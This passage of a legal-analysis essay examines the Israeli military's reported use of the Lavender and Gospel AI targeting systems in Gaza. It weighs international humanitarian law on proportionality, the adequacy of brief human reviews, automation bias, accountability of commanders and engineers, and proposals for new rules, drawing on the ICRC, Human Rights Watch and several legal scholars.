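Schmitt notes in his Lieber Institute article that neither Lavender nor Gospel estimates civilian harm. Planners deal with proportionality and precautions after the intelligence staff have identified a target. This implies, though Schmitt does not say so, that if the strikes were disproportionate, the fault lay in the limits commanders set and the way officers applied them, rather than in Lavender's inaccuracy.

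Other software may have contributed to the estimates. Sylvia writes that the IDF claims its models generate them, and sees no reason to doubt their accuracy given the quality of Israeli intelligence. That now looks too generous because, according to Reuters, the military often relied on a crude model like the phone count that The Washington Post described, instead of extensively watching the building it was about to bomb. Such a model can mislead, since a district that has lost three-quarters of its residents may still contain a house full of displaced relatives. A commander can rely on a reasonable estimate that turns out to be wrong, but not on one that leaves out information the army could easily have obtained.

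Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, gives the software a larger role. She argued in Just Security in December 2023 that AI removes the shortage of staff and time that used to protect junior operatives, whom an army would not normally pursue because killing them has little military effect. She was responding to reports about Gospel, four months before Lavender became public. She cited Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. She extended the argument to Lavender in an April 2024 interview with Responsible Statecraft, *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*.

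Rosen's argument is compatible with Schmitt's. Commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept, but a high limit for junior militants has little effect if the army can name only a few of them. Lavender reportedly supplied the names of these militants, whose deaths bring the least military advantage and therefore justify the least civilian harm under the proportionality rule. The death toll had other causes too, and Rosen mentions looser targeting rules, large bombs and Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians.

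Dorsey and Moffett see the same pattern more widely. They use "warification" to mean a process in which armies interpret the law under the pressure of war until more people, places and technologies count as legitimate parts of the war. They write that the result of AI targeting is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets". Most of their evidence comes from the 2026 war in Iran, and they mention Lavender only once, so their article does little to establish what happened in Gaza.

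Sylvia charges more specifically that the Israeli military used AI to expand and speed up its targeting when it could have used it to make targeting more accurate. The number of strikes supports the claim about speed, but the claim about accuracy rests largely on Abraham's sources, who said, among other things, that the army stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants. If that is true, it weakens any later claim that the expected harm was reasonable, because the army could not find out whether its estimates were too low without counting the dead.

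### Ten strikes

In a hypothetical example, an army bombs ten men in their homes, expecting each strike to kill 15 civilians in addition to the target. Nine of the men are junior militants, and one is a civilian whom the army has wrongly identified. If the strikes otherwise go as expected, they kill nine militants and 151 civilians, or almost 17 civilians for each militant. This is not an estimate of deaths in Gaza, where 15 was reportedly a limit and not an average.

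Before each strike, the commander has to ask whether 15 civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the advantage of killing the target. If the commander knows that one of ten targets is a civilian, but not which one, he should reduce the expected advantage of each strike by a tenth and raise the expected civilian deaths from 15 to 15.1, which hardly changes the comparison. Finding the mistake and canceling that strike would save 16 civilians. Leaving the mistake in place but choosing ten strikes expected to kill only five bystanders each would save 100.

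The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) explains that IHL assesses specific attacks, not the outcome of a whole conflict. If 15 civilian deaths are excessive for one junior militant, all ten strikes are unlawful. If a reasonable commander could accept 15, all ten may be lawful. Neither conclusion requires comparing 151 civilians with nine militants. The total can still serve as evidence, because a commander whose strikes repeatedly kill 15 people cannot reasonably keep expecting three.

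The law on when states may use force has a separate proportionality test, which concerns the scale of a state's self-defense as a whole. Lawyers disagree about whether it still applies once a war has begun. In December 2023 the IDF spokesman Jonathan Conricus called a ratio of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive", and JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) suggests he may have had this test in mind. An army can also limit total harm to civilians as a matter of policy. According to Reuters, the Israeli military used to cap the number of civilians its strikes could put at risk each day, but removed the cap after 7 October.

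## Does the law require meaningful human judgment, and who answers if it is missing?

No IHL treaty sets a minimum time for reviewing a target, and none uses the phrase "meaningful human judgment". In the debate about Lavender, the phrase means human deliberation with enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. Most legal analysts think existing law requires something close to this, because an officer who has no way to find out whether a target is lawful cannot carry out the duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. They disagree about whether the reported reviews fell short and who would be responsible if they did.

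### How the duty follows from the rules on precautions

Approving a strike does not verify the target unless someone who plans or decides on the attack has looked at evidence that could show the man to be a civilian, and can stop the strike if it does. How long this takes depends on the case, so a fixed minimum time would make little sense.

In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), the ICRC accepts that IHL does not explicitly prohibit or regulate military AI, but holds that the law requires individuals to determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful. Software may help them, for instance by estimating civilian casualties. Someone who attacks solely on the basis of its output is, in the ICRC's words, "a human rubber stamp", because they have ignored other information that was reasonably available.

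Zhou and Greipl (2024) had taken the same position in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making*, on the ICRC's blog, writing that a system's outputs "can inform but must not replace human judgement" and that users need enough time to question the outputs and check them against another source. They urged particular caution with software that predicts the risk posed by individuals, because relying on it could be unlawful, depending on the training data.

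Neither Zhou and Greipl nor the submission's section on military decision-making names any Israeli system. *Algorithms of war*, a post by Stewart and Hinds (2023) on the ICRC's blog, appeared five months before the Lavender report. The ICRC was therefore stating a general standard, not ruling on Israel's conduct.

The ICRC's views do not bind states, but the requirement that a person make the legal determination follows closely from Article 57. Some of the ICRC's practical advice goes further, such as its recommendation that developers retest a system whenever its intended use changes or a modification alters its effects. Under that advice, the Israeli army should have rechecked Lavender's accuracy after lowering the threshold or broadening the definition of "Hamas operative". No treaty spells out such a duty, although Wolf's argument that an army must first learn its error rate implies much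 the same duty.

### The dispute over the 20-second review

Bo and Dorsey published an early legal criticism, *The 'Need' for Speed*, on 4 April 2024, the day after Abraham's report. They discuss Lavender at length but never mention the 20 seconds. They base their argument about speed on an official's remark, from an earlier +972 investigation into Gospel, that "there is no time to delve deep into the target". They argue that staff who work this way, and whose superiors judge them by how many targets they produce, can hardly be taking constant care to spare civilians, as the law requires. They conclude cautiously that it is "very difficult to see how" the soldiers were meeting their obligations.

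Bo and Dorsey would object to such haste even without software. They think software makes the problem worse because people tend to act when they would do better to wait, so a longer list of targets leads to more strikes. They recommend what Stewart and Hinds call tactical patience, which means using extra time to learn more about a situation and develop other options.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, Israeli legal researchers Mimran and Dahan call the reported 20-second review alarming "if accurate", but say it belongs to a "very preliminary" stage. They say the intelligence officer's suggestion then goes to a target room, where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers examine it and sometimes reject it. Schmitt's Lieber Institute article similarly describes the review of Lavender's output as "but one step" in a longer process.

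This answer holds only if someone in the later stages checked again whether the man was a militant. If they only estimated civilian deaths and chose a bomb, the 20 seconds were the only check on his status. One of Abraham's officers, whom Bo and Dorsey quote, said that for junior targets "the only question was" whether the expected collateral damage allowed an attack on the building. Neither Schmitt nor Mimran and Dahan discuss that testimony. Mimran and Dahan rely on the military's account of its procedures, and the assurance they cite about separate approval by operational, legal and intelligence authorities was about Gospel, not Lavender.

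Schmitt also points out that some targets take little time to verify. A rocket launcher is easy to recognize, but verifying a suspected fighter who is not in a firefight takes "far greater effort". A junior militant at home with his family is one of the harder cases, so by Schmitt's reasoning a 20-second check would be defensible only if other people had already done most of the verification.

An army could reply that it had no time for more. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, accepts that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but argues that an army should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure that it then invokes" as an excuse. It cites legal scholarship rather than a court ruling. The argument is strong for strikes on junior militants in their homes, where the army created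 the hurry by deciding to attack so many so quickly, but it would be much weaker for a strike on a rocket crew about to fire.

### Seventeen minutes per target

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher based in Canada, tested in Opinio Juris whether legal review could have kept up with the Israeli air force's strikes. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran had said that at most 50 lawyers were available to the command responsible for Gaza. Allowing for shifts, other duties and lawyers not yet mobilized, Elliott assumed that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Each lawyer would then have had just under 17 minutes per target. Elliott finds it implausible that so few people could have reviewed targets diligently at that pace, amid the trauma and fury that followed 7 October.

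This is evidence of general haste, but it is weak evidence about Lavender. The 3,600 targets were of all kinds, and the army had probably validated some of them before the war. The 100 hours ended well before the army reportedly approved the sweeping use of Lavender's lists. The result also depends heavily on the assumed number of lawyers. With 20 on duty, each target would have had 33 minutes.

To reconcile the IDF's account with the officers', Elliott suggests that software built to help analysts became "a validation tool" once the war began, and that commanders approved its suggestions with little deliberation.

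Brian Cox, a legal academic and former US military lawyer, objected in the comments under the article that not every strike needs a lawyer's review. He wrote that legal review is good practice when there is time, but that trained commanders can apply the law themselves and routinely do. He also objected to accusing an army of widespread crimes on the word of anonymous sources whose reliability Elliott could not assess, and compared this to convicting someone on hearsay.

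Elliott replied that Israel itself cites legal review as evidence that its air strikes are lawful, so it is fair to ask whether the review was adequate. He accepted that soldiers under fire must sometimes decide quickly. But Israel had no ground troops in Gaza in the first days, and he doubted that all 3,600 targets were active rocket sites. He argued that most of them should have gone through the slower process for planned strikes. He defended using anonymous testimony because people with such information have good reasons to hide their names and many of the reported facts match the IDF's own statements.

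Cox is right that Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, not to have one approve each attack. But someone still has to verify the target. Cox himself recalls several occasions when concerns he raised prevented strikes that would have killed civilians, which shows the value of careful review. His warning about anonymous sources would be decisive in a criminal trial, but their testimony can still justify an investigation.

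### Automation bias and the role of engineers

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, could make even a longer review ineffective. The ICRC considers it particularly strong under the stress of armed conflict. Schmitt acknowledges the risk but says that soldiers often trust their own instincts more than a machine, and that commanders dislike giving up control. He adds that distrusting the machine can also endanger civilians if an analyst dismisses a correct warning. Mimran and Dahan, who defend the Israeli procedures, concede that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting.

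Nobody has published data on which tendency was stronger among Israeli analysts. But the officers' account does not depend on the answer, because they said the army did not require them to examine the intelligence behind a junior target. Under that policy, even a skeptical officer could have approved the same names in the same 20 seconds.

Operators may also be unable to tell why a machine-learning system gave someone a high rating. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), Klaudia Klonowska, a doctoral researcher in international law in Amsterdam, notes that the law does not explicitly require such systems to be explainable. An officer could verify a target from independent intelligence without understanding the software, but an explanation would help. If it showed that a man's rating depended mainly on his phone, for instance, the officer would know to ask who was using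 it. Mimran and Dahan report the IDF's statement that Gospel shows analysts the information behind its recommendations, but cite no similar assurance about Lavender.

Klonowska surveyed what experts had written about the Israeli systems by June 2024 and found two approaches. Some experts start from human duties and ask whether soldiers met their obligations, whatever tools they used. Others start from the technology and ask whether this kind of software makes violations more likely. She wants more research of the second kind. Better orders and training might solve the problem if commanders misused a helpful database, but might not if an endless supply of targets wears down human review in any army. An officer quoted by Abraham seemed to describe this pressure when he said, "You have another 36,000 waiting." But commanders decided how much checking each name needed.

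She also thinks experts have largely neglected the engineers. Somebody had to choose whose data to label "Hamas operative" and decide whether 90 percent accuracy was good enough. These choices affect whom the army attacks, even though they look technical. The engineers may not have made both, since intelligence staff checked the sample.

### Responsibility of the state and of individuals

In their Verfassungsblog article, Wiese and Langer reject the idea that AI creates a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is to blame. Programmers choose the training data and safeguards, commanders decide how the army will use the system, and operators decide whether to accept a name. Any of them can break the law. An officer who had control and did not use it cannot plead a lack of control, and deciding to give up control may itself be a violation.

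This is convincing when applied to Israel's responsibility as a state. Under Article 91 of the Protocol and the matching customary rule, a state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations. A claimant would need a court with jurisdiction, but would not have to show which engineer or officer was at fault. Schmitt adds that the state remains responsible even when soldiers exceed their authority. If analysts skipped checks that the IDF's procedures required, Israel could not use those procedures as a defense.

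Convicting an individual is harder because a prosecutor usually has to prove what the accused knew or intended. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that this leaves a gap in accountability. Suppose an operator approves a strike on a civilian whom Lavender has marked as a militant. The operator meant to attack a fighter and may have made an honest mistake, the commander did not choose the target, and the engineer had never heard of him.

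Scharf and Bazzy would fill the accountability gap mainly with command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. They propose treating software as a "digital subordinate" that a commander must test, monitor and override when necessary. A commander could not escape liability by not asking about errors. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers and procurement officers as commanders of a kind, because their choices influence which targets a system recommends.

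The reported facts fit the "should have known" standard well. If the army's own check found that one in ten of the people marked had been marked by mistake, a commander who saw the result could not claim ignorance. But command responsibility normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and software cannot commit one because it has no intentions. If the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime to hold the commander responsible for. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the doctrine, but Article 22 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Defense lawyers would surely raise a similar objection to a "digital subordinate". The doctrine also requires effective control over others, which developers rarely have.

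Scharf and Bazzy's other route is accessory liability. In 2014 the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga as an accessory to crimes in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and support, aware that the attackers were likely to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy think that people who knowingly contribute to a dangerous targeting system could be similarly liable. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because Katanga helped people who intended to commit crimes. Knowing that a list contains errors could be evidence of recklessness, but it is not the same as sharing or assisting a plan to kill civilians.

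Any prosecution would also face problems of proof. Several systems and many people may contribute to one strike, and the software may have changed since the strike. Because Lavender's threshold reportedly changed from day to day, an investigator would need the targeted man's rating, the threshold at the time of the strike and a record of what the operator saw. Scharf and Bazzy themselves attribute roughly 25,000 deaths in Gaza to strikes on targets identified by AI, but their footnote gives a count of targets and a source for the overall death toll, which do not establish that number.

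Mimran and Dahan would not hold designers criminally liable, because the commander makes the final decision. This reasoning seems fair when applied to an engineer who did not know how the army would use the ratings, but it is less persuasive for one who knew that the training data included civil defense workers and that officers were approving strikes without further checks.

### Proposals for new rules

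Scharf and Bazzy oppose a new treaty. They doubt that states would accept one, and they worry that negotiations could weaken the Geneva Conventions. They also reject strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault.

Human Rights Watch asks for much more than existing law provides. It wants immediate transparency about the role of AI in the use of force, and an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states guarantee, among other things, that such systems are explainable and traceable and do not work faster than their users can think. The IDF could argue that the phrase "as the basis for" exempts Lavender, since it already says that a person's presence in its database is never the sole basis for an attack. A duty to record what other intelligence an officer consulted would be harder to avoid.

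Diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons more than on decision-support systems. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called in August for a binding agreement on autonomous and AI-guided weapons. In its 2025 submission, the ICRC sought binding rules for autonomous weapons but offered only preliminary recommendations for decision-support systems. Bo and Dorsey had complained about this imbalance in 2024. They suggested discussing decision support in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, because adding it to the existing talks on autonomous weapons might delay those talks.

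A more modest proposal is to review the software before an army uses it. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Mimran and Dahan consider Lavender a means of warfare that needs such a review, but Bo and Dorsey think that decision-support systems do not fit squarely into the article. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 36 is customary law and therefore binds Israel. Mimran and Dahan go beyond existing law in also proposing that a second authority approve every target an AI system suggests, after legal advisers and other experts have examined it, "without exceptions". If the officers' account is accurate, the army did not apply such a rule to junior militants in the autumn of 2023.
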